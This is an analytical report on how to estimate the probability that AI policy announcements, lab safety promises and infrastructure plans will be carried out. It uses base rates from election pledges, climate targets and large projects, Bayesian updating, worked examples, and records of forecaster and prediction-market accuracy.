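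The first two stages, which needed the least preparation by other bodies, began on time. The other two were postponed by 16 and 12 months. Companies were supposed to follow the high-risk rules by relying on technical standards that spell out, for example, how to test a system for accuracy. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organizations to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they were far from finished. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act. These delays resemble the chain of approvals that Pressman and Wildavsky described much more closely than the British case does.

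Even the stages that took effect on time had parts that were late. The code of practice for developers of general-purpose models was due by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the developers' duties took effect.

The delay was also a choice, since lawmakers could have kept the dates and given companies temporary guidance. Industry groups and several governments had lobbied for a delay. But at least half a year before the Commission proposed it, anyone who looked could see that the standards were missing. A legal deadline binds companies much more firmly than it binds the legislature that set it, so a forecaster should check whether the supporting documents exist before relying on the date.

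By October 2025, the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. Many are built around supercomputers that the EU and its member states had already paid for or planned, so the number of factories overstates the amount of new hardware.

"AI gigafactories" would be several times larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, and the Commission later spoke of up to five. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, which were easy to submit, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The Commission had planned to open the formal competition by the end of 2025, but it missed that date and had chosen no sites by then. Most of the money was supposed to come from companies and national governments, which had not yet committed it.

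### China's targets for 2020 and 2025

China's State Council published its AI development plan in 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from 2015, covers some of the things AI depends on, including chips and robots. Both set numerical targets, so they look easy to score.

| Goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the core AI industry, 2020 | 150 billion yuan | About 150 billion or 300 billion, depending on the estimate |
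| Size of the core AI industry, 2025 | 400 billion yuan | Over 900 billion by 2024 |
| Domestic share of core components and materials, 2020 | 40% | About 16% for chips |
| Chinese brands' share of the country's industrial robot market, 2025 | 70% | 57% in 2024 |

The two estimates for 2020 come from iResearch, a Chinese market research firm, and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. China barely reached its target according to iResearch, but reached twice the target according to CAICT. The estimates differ because they count different companies as part of the "core" industry, a term the 2017 plan did not define precisely. The definition hardly matters for the 2025 target because that target was so low. The plan also set targets for "related" industries, but these can't be scored reliably because the category could include almost any company that uses AI.

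The plan's less precise goals matter more. China was supposed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 offers mixed evidence on its progress. On major benchmarks, the best American models' lead over the best Chinese ones shrank from double digits at the end of 2023 to almost nothing a year later. But American organizations produced 40 notable models in 2024, while Chinese ones produced 15. China had caught up faster in quality than in quantity, which is roughly what the plan aimed for, but it had not taken the lead.

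China's clearest miss was its 40% target for chips. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China produced about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020, and that Chinese-owned companies produced less than 6%. Foreign companies' factories in China produced the rest of the 16%. China fell far short of 40% whether or not their output counts toward the target.

Evaluations of Made in China 2025 as a whole disagree. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reviewed more than 260 goals and concluded that China had achieved over 86% of them. The same year, Bloomberg's economists looked at 13 key technologies and found that China led the world in five and was catching up in seven. The newspaper counted how many of its own goals China had met, giving small goals the same weight as large ones, while Bloomberg's economists compared China with its competitors. A country can meet most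 of its goals and still miss the few that matter most for AI, and China's record on advanced chips suggests that it did.

Neither result shows how much the plans caused. Chinese companies would have invested heavily in AI after 2022 even without the 2017 plan. American export controls also made advanced chips harder to buy and gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own. The plans have been a good guide to which industries Beijing would keep supporting, but a poor guide to how soon those industries would reach a given level.

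### How the G7 gets high scores

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores whether the G7's members keep the promises their leaders make at summits, including those about AI. It picks some of the commitments from each summit and looks for action by each of the seven countries and the EU before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance or for doing the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

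Across all subjects, the group's scores average about three-quarters, far above most of the rates in the American audits. Part of the difference comes from the group's scoring method, which gives half credit for work that has only been started. If three of the eight members fully carry out an AI commitment and the other five make a start, the average is +0.375, which converts to 69%, although only 38% of the members did what they promised. Giving the same half credit to recommendations that the Wilson Center counted as partly implemented or in progress raises the American plan's score from 7% to 37%, or to 55% if unverifiable recommendations are excluded.

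The wording of the promises also makes progress easier to show. Leaders often agree to "promote", "support" or "advance" something, and a single speech or grant may be enough. The group does not ask whether a government was already planning the action before the summit. Governments also publicize what they have done far more than what they have dropped. Analysts choose which commitments to score, and they cannot easily include those that leave no public trace.

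Many of the G7's AI promises are also easy to keep. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders asked their ministers to set up a joint process on generative AI by the end of the year, and the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers that October. In 2024 they called for an action plan on AI in the workplace, and their labor ministers adopted one within three months. These commitments produced results, but the results were documents that officials could agree on among themselves. High compliance with such promises is little help in predicting whether the G20 will agree to Burnham's accord, which would need support from countries with much less in common.

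### Funding, legislation and changes of government

Tasks with their own budget and a single responsible body have the best record. Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 leading models, while the bill to regulate the companies developing those models made no progress. The American personnel office's job category for AI specialists had a legal deadline but, like many of the tasks in that audit, depended on agencies that lacked the expertise to carry it out. A budget helps only if the money is committed. The EU's gigafactories had a stated budget from the first day, but most of the money was to come from other funders.

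Executives act faster than legislatures, but their actions are easier to undo. Trump repealed Biden's 150 requirements with a signature, and an order of January 23, 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed officials to review every action taken under them. Repealing the EU's AI Act would take a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most member states, so there is reason to expect further delays and amendments before any repeal. China's regulators have also moved faster than its lawmakers. They have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI since 2022, while a general AI law was on the State Council's legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025.

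New governments have changed less than their announcements suggest. The Trump administration replaced Biden's guidance on how agencies should use AI, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the new version contains similar elements and gives agencies more discretion. Agencies still have chief AI officers. The administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Wilson Center counts the renamed institute's tests of Chinese models among the Action Plan's clearest results. The use-case inventories from Trump's 2020 order likewise survived under Biden, because Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

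The AI plans that a new government drops tend to be expensive and unfinished, or closely associated with its predecessor. Britain's Labour government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh within a month of taking office in 2024, saying that the Conservatives had never set aside the money. Ten months later it announced £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city.

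## Turning a statement into a probability

Forecasters have only a few years of AI statements to learn from. Political parties, companies with climate targets and builders of large projects have been making promises for much longer, and researchers have counted how many they kept. Forecasters can use these counts as a starting estimate for an AI promise if the older promises resemble it.

### Promises outside AI

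*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined whether parties kept over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could settle whether the party had kept it, which ruled out lines such as "we support fair treatment for all". They then looked for that evidence in laws, decrees and budget figures. In a trial on 40 pledges, pairs of researchers agreed on the grade 93% of the time, much more often than the two people who scored the White House AI commitments.

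An earlier version, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers 54 campaigns. Parties that went on to govern made 8,547 pledges in those campaigns and fulfilled 5,044 of them (59%) at least in part. The rate was 89% for the 755 pledges to leave something as it was and 56% for the pledges to change something.

British governments, which all ruled alone with a majority, at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges. A party in a majority coalition had about two-thirds lower odds of keeping a pledge than a party ruling alone with a majority, after adjusting for economic growth, time in office and other factors. A second legislative chamber or a federal system made no clear difference, so coalition partners seem to be a bigger obstacle than either.

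In Germany, even opposition parties had 45% of their pledges at least partly fulfilled, sometimes because the winners had made the same pledge or because any government would have adopted the policy. A fulfillment rate of 59% therefore overstates how much a forecaster can learn from a pledge.

Corporate climate targets are more like AI companies' safety pledges, because a company usually sets its own target and reports its own result. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 reached their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 never disclosed the outcome.

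The fulfillment rate is 88% without the silent companies and 61% if they all count as failures. The true rate is probably in between. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to work out the results for silent companies that had promised an absolute cut, and found that 63% of them had missed, so a missing result is evidence of failure but not proof. If the same share of all 320 silent companies missed, the true rate was about 72%.

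The companies faced few consequences for missing a target or going silent about it. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors and no general fall in environmental ratings, although the same ratings had risen when companies announced their targets. Companies were more likely to drop their targets silently in countries that required environmental disclosure (34%) than elsewhere (22%). One possible reason is that companies under more pressure see less risk in dropping a target quietly than in missing it. AI companies could respond to disclosure laws in the same way.

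Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled a database of more than 16,000 large projects from 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, but only 8.5% finish both on budget and on time. So fewer than one in five of the projects that finish on budget also finish on time.

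Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting. A planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far they overran, and places the new project in that range. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a group of 172 road projects in which 80% had overruns of 32% or less. A planner willing to accept a 50% risk of overrun would add 15% to the estimate, and one accepting only a 20% risk would add 32%. Percentiles like these are safer than averages, which can be unstable. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites average overruns of 45% for rail and 20% for roads, but *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that the worst computing projects overrun by so much that there is no stable average for computing projects.

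Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, has one of the worst records. Odenweller and Ueckerdt's *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* tracked 190 plants that developers had scheduled for 2023. The plans totaled 4.3 gigawatts (GW) in 2021, 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1.0 GW in 2023. Only 0.3 GW opened on time, which was 7% of the capacity planned in 2021 and 30% of the capacity planned in 2023.

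The 7% overstates how well the 2021 announcements did, because most of the 0.3 GW came from plants that joined the list later. Almost none of the plants announced in 2021 opened on time. Of the capacity on the 2021 list, 86% was late and 14% disappeared. No plant opened on time without a final investment decision at least a year ahead. Of the capacity that had such a decision in 2022, or was already under construction, only 8% opened on time. A newer count by the same research group, IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, puts the on-time share at 4%.

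| Record | Fulfillment rate | Closest AI statements | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election pledges | 59%, at least in part | National AI strategies, promised laws | Parties usually have years to act |
| Climate targets for 2020 | 61% to 88% | Voluntary safety commitments | Emissions are easier to measure than safety |
| Large projects | 8.5% on budget and on time | Data centers, public supercomputers | Data centers often repeat one design |
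| Green hydrogen | 7% of capacity on time | Data centers with no power or customer | Hydrogen plants lacked buyers |

Data center developers have done far better than hydrogen developers, with about a quarter to a third of their projects behind schedule in 2025. The hydrogen rate is a reasonable guide only to the least advanced data center plans.

### Updating on the statement

A forecast starts with the chance that the organization would take the action if it had said nothing. Bayes' rule then shows how much the statement should change that chance. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

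odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often organizations make a statement when they are going to act, divided by how often they make it when they aren't. Suppose 90% of labs that will let outsiders test a new model announce it in advance, as do 30% of labs that won't. The ratio is 3. If the chance of outside testing was 40% before the announcement, or odds of 2 to 3, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

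A statement that every lab makes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the forecast. The ratio also measures the strength of evidence better than the change in percentage points. A promise that raises a forecast from 5% to 30% has a ratio of about 8. One that raises it from 40% to 75% adds more points but has a ratio of only 4.5.

The starting chance has to be the one that applied before anyone knew whether the lab would make a statement, because silence can also be evidence. In the same example, a lab that says nothing about outside testing has only a 9% chance of allowing it. Starting from that 9% and multiplying the odds by 3 would give 22% instead of the correct 67%.

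Forecasters can also count a statement twice. A measured fulfillment rate already includes the effect of the announcement, because it covers only organizations that made one. Forecasters can use that rate in place of the whole calculation or to check the result, but not as the starting probability. Likewise, a second press release that repeats the first adds almost no evidence.

### Checking the result

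A forecaster can also estimate the probability from the three causes of failure. This means multiplying the chance that the intention lasts, the chance that institutions approve in time if it does, and the chance that the means exist if they do. The forecaster then adds the chance that the action comes about only by another route.

total = main route + (1 − main route) × chance of another route if the main one fails

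How much the other route adds to the probability depends on how the question is worded. If OpenAI gives up a site, the site can't become OpenAI's data center, but another company may still build there, as Microsoft agreed to do at Abilene. A forecast of national computing capacity should include that possibility.

When the two methods disagree by more than a few percentage points, at least one input is probably wrong, and finding it is more useful than averaging the answers. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same person chose both sets of inputs.

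### A data center due in 12 months

Suppose a developer with a customer, permits and a power contract started work on a building three months ago and says it will open in 12 months. Construction would then take 15 months, the middle of the usual 12 to 18, so the chance of opening by that date would be about 50% without the announcement. Perhaps 80% of developers who are on course to open by then would name that date, along with 40% of those who aren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and the announcement raises the odds from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

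The check gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.75, or 68%. The question is about this developer's building, so the outcome can't happen another way. The last two columns of the table change one input at a time.

| Input | Value | Measured or judged | Low and high values | Resulting forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without the announcement | 50% | Judged from measured building times | 35%, 65% | 52%, 79% |
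| Likelihood ratio | 2 | Judged | 1.2, 4 | 55%, 80% |
| Developer still wants the building | 95% | Judged | 85%, 99% | 61%, 71% |
| Remaining approvals come in time | 95% | Judged | 80%, 99% | 57%, 71% |
| Equipment, power and staff arrive in time | 75% | Judged with the help of measured delay rates | 50%, 90% | 45%, 81% |

The means to carry out the plan matter most, so a satellite image of cooling units and generators on the site six months from now would be better evidence than another assurance from the developer. The result also fits the delay rates measured for 2025.

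Extending the deadline from 12 months to 24 might raise the chance that the means arrive to 95%, which would raise the forecast to 86%. With no site, customer or power contract, the 12-month forecast should be close to zero, as it was for hydrogen plants at the concept stage.

### A draft export rule

Suppose the US Commerce Department has sent other agencies a draft rule that would require licenses for a new group of chip buyers, and we want to forecast whether the requirement will take effect within 12 months. Before taking the draft into account, we might put the chance at 20%. If the department circulates a draft in 90% of the cases where a rule takes effect within a year and in 15% of the cases where none does, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the forecast rises to 60%.

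The check is less favorable. Multiplying the three chances gives 46%, and a small allowance for another route, such as an act of Congress, brings the total to 49%.

| Input | Value | Measured or judged | Low and high values | Resulting forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without a draft | 20% | Judged | 15%, 30% | 51%, 72% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | Judged | 3, 10 | 43%, 71% |
| Officials still want the rule | 65% | Judged | 40%, 85% | 32%, 63% |
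| Other agencies agree in time | 75% | Judged | 60%, 90% | 40%, 58% |
| Staff can finish the rule | 95% | Judged | 85%, 99% | 44%, 51% |
| Another route | 5% | Judged | 0%, 15% | 46%, 54% |

The 11-point gap comes mainly from the assumption that officials seldom circulate drafts they later drop. They dropped the worldwide permit draft of February 2026 after 15 days, and abandoned drafts that never leak leave little trace. If officials circulate a draft in 25% of the cases where no rule follows, the ratio falls to 3.6 and the first method gives 47%. A forecast of about 50% is therefore more sensible than 60%.

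None of the inputs is measured. The closest measured figure is the 56% of pledges for change that governing parties at least partly kept. A draft rule is further along than a campaign pledge, which would make the probability higher, but 12 months is much less than a full term, which would make it lower.

The probability depends most on the officials' intention. Upcoming trade talks with China would be a good reason to lower the estimate, since the administration gave up its H20 restriction during such talks. The estimate for China's own draft controls on AI exports should probably be higher, because the ministry has published them and exporters already have to register.

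### A lab's promise to pause

Suppose a lab promises to pause training if a model crosses a danger threshold before the matching safeguards are ready. We want to estimate the probability that it will hold back its main training for at least two weeks in the next 12 months, for any reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. An estimate of 35% for a lab with no such promise is mostly a judgment, because two companies in one unusual year are too few to give a reliable rate, and the rate would also have to account for labs that did not pause.

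The promise itself hardly changes the forecast, because a lab that doesn't want to pause can still make it while the threshold seems far off. If 60% of the labs that will pause have made such a promise, and so have 50% of those that won't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 and the forecast rises to 39%.

For the check, the condition for the promised pause has to be met first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model crosses the threshold and, if it does, a 40% chance that the safeguards aren't ready. The chance of both is then 24%. A crossing is quite likely because models have been crossing thresholds quickly. Epoch AI reports that three of the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework went up in 2025 alone. If the condition is met, the lab still has to keep its promise, overcome any objections and be able to stop, so the chance of the promised pause is only about 6%. Pauses for other reasons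 bring the total chance of a pause to 39%.

| Input | Value | Measured or judged | Low and high values | Resulting forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without a promise | 35% | Judged from two pauses in 2026 | 10%, 60% | 12%, 64% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | Judged | 1, 2 | 35%, 52% |
| Threshold crossed, safeguards not ready | 24% | Judged | 10%, 50% | 37%, 43% |
| Lab keeps its promise | 30% | Judged | 10%, 70% | 36%, 44% |
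| Investors, customers and governments do not prevent it | 90% | Judged | 70%, 99% | 38%, 39% |
| Lab is able to stop | 95% | Judged | 80%, 99% | 38%, 39% |
| Pause for another reason | 35% | Judged from the same two pauses | 10%, 60% | 16%, 62% |

The two methods agree here mostly because both rely on the same 35%, which is by far the most influential input. Incidents and the lab's reaction to them therefore deserve more attention than the wording of its promise. The estimated probability that the promise itself will cause a pause is 6%, not 39%.

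### How forecasters have done on labs and policy

Few published records of AI forecasts separate questions about what labs and governments will do from other questions. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions that its own team has graded since 2018. The team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if partial hits count as misses. Of the seven predictions labeled policy, three were hits, three were partial hits and one was a miss.

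Some of the grades are generous. The team gave partial credit to a forecast that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." The predictions also have no probabilities attached, so a failed long shot counts the same as a failed prediction made with confidence.

The survey behind Epoch AI's figures did ask its 421 participants for probabilities. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework would rise in 2025, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. Epoch AI thinks the weapons forecast was too low mainly because people underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Some may also have expected OpenAI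 to avoid reporting an increase.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the three median forecasts together score 0.26. Three closely related questions are far too few to show that forecasters did worse than chance. The survey had a fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question could not be answered. Companies can void a forecasting question in this way by changing their own policies.

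*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers a larger set of forecasts, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities from the forecasting website Metaculus. It finds that the site's forecasts beat simple baselines. Their Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, slightly better than always saying 50%. The questions were about AI in general, so the results don't show how well people predict labs' decisions or new laws.

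### What market prices add

Prediction markets let people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Many contracts are about AI labs, but they are hard to count fairly. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI release a new frontier model?* lists 24 contracts on a single OpenAI release, most or all for different days. Someone who answered No to every one would have been right about 23 (96%) without knowing anything about OpenAI. A fair count would treat all 24 as one question.

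Badly worded contracts are also a problem. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a contract on the exchange Kalshi about which AI model would be ranked top that month. The rule did not specify which ranking to use, and different rankings could have produced different winners, so the researchers left the contract out of their results.

Some traders may also know the outcome in advance. In December 2025, The Information reported that four accounts on the prediction market Polymarket made a total of over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The bets raised suspicions that the traders had inside information, though four winning bets don't prove it. If insiders do trade, the price is more useful to other people, but it is weaker evidence of how well outsiders can forecast.

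*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that, on average, buyers of Polymarket's technology contracts lost money on those priced below 10 cents and made money on those priced at 90 cents or more. The losses on the contracts below 10 cents were not statistically clear when contracts were weighted by the amount of money in them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political events are usually too close to 50%, so an event priced at 70% tends to happen more than 70% of the time. A forecaster using market prices for AI policy could reasonably move them slightly away from 50%.

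The most useful result for predicting dates comes from outside AI. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined every trade on Polymarket up to September 2026. One day before the first reports, prices pointed the right way for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, but for all 51 central bank decisions, which had known dates. In sets of geopolitical contracts with different deadlines, about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would happen at all.

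With such a set of contracts, a forecaster can separate whether an event will happen from when. A week before the US strike on Iran in February 2026, a contract for a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents and one for a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders gave a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if one came, a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) that it would come by the end of February. It came on February 28. Someone who saw only the first contract would have thought that traders considered a strike unlikely. Forecasts about release dates and draft rules also need one estimate of whether the event will happen and another of when.

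### Believing announcements and expecting no change

People who believe announcements overpay for contracts that pay out if something happens. InGame describes a study of Kalshi contracts about a single named person, company or target, in which contracts priced around 46% paid out only 21% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to always bet that nothing will happen because nothing usually does. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* describes a trading program built on this idea. About 73% of Polymarket's contracts end in No, but the program has lost money because that frequency is already reflected in the prices. If No costs 75 cents and pays a dollar 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses 1.7 cents per contract on average. A forecaster who always answered No would also have missed every event that did happen, however good their accuracy looked.

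Forecasters made both mistakes in a single tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about technology and global risks, and 38 of the questions now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

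Doubting all predictions, or trusting them all, would have made one set of these forecasts better and the other worse. Hydrogen needed new plants, buyers and subsidies all at once, while AI labs could improve their models mostly with their own money and staff. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI reports that the median participant in its survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Todd found that later forecasts also tended to be too low. But Epoch AI's participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

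Two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule therefore seems a sensible starting point for one-time decisions, such as passing a law, and the trend rule for quantities that a company has been increasing every year, such as spending. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.
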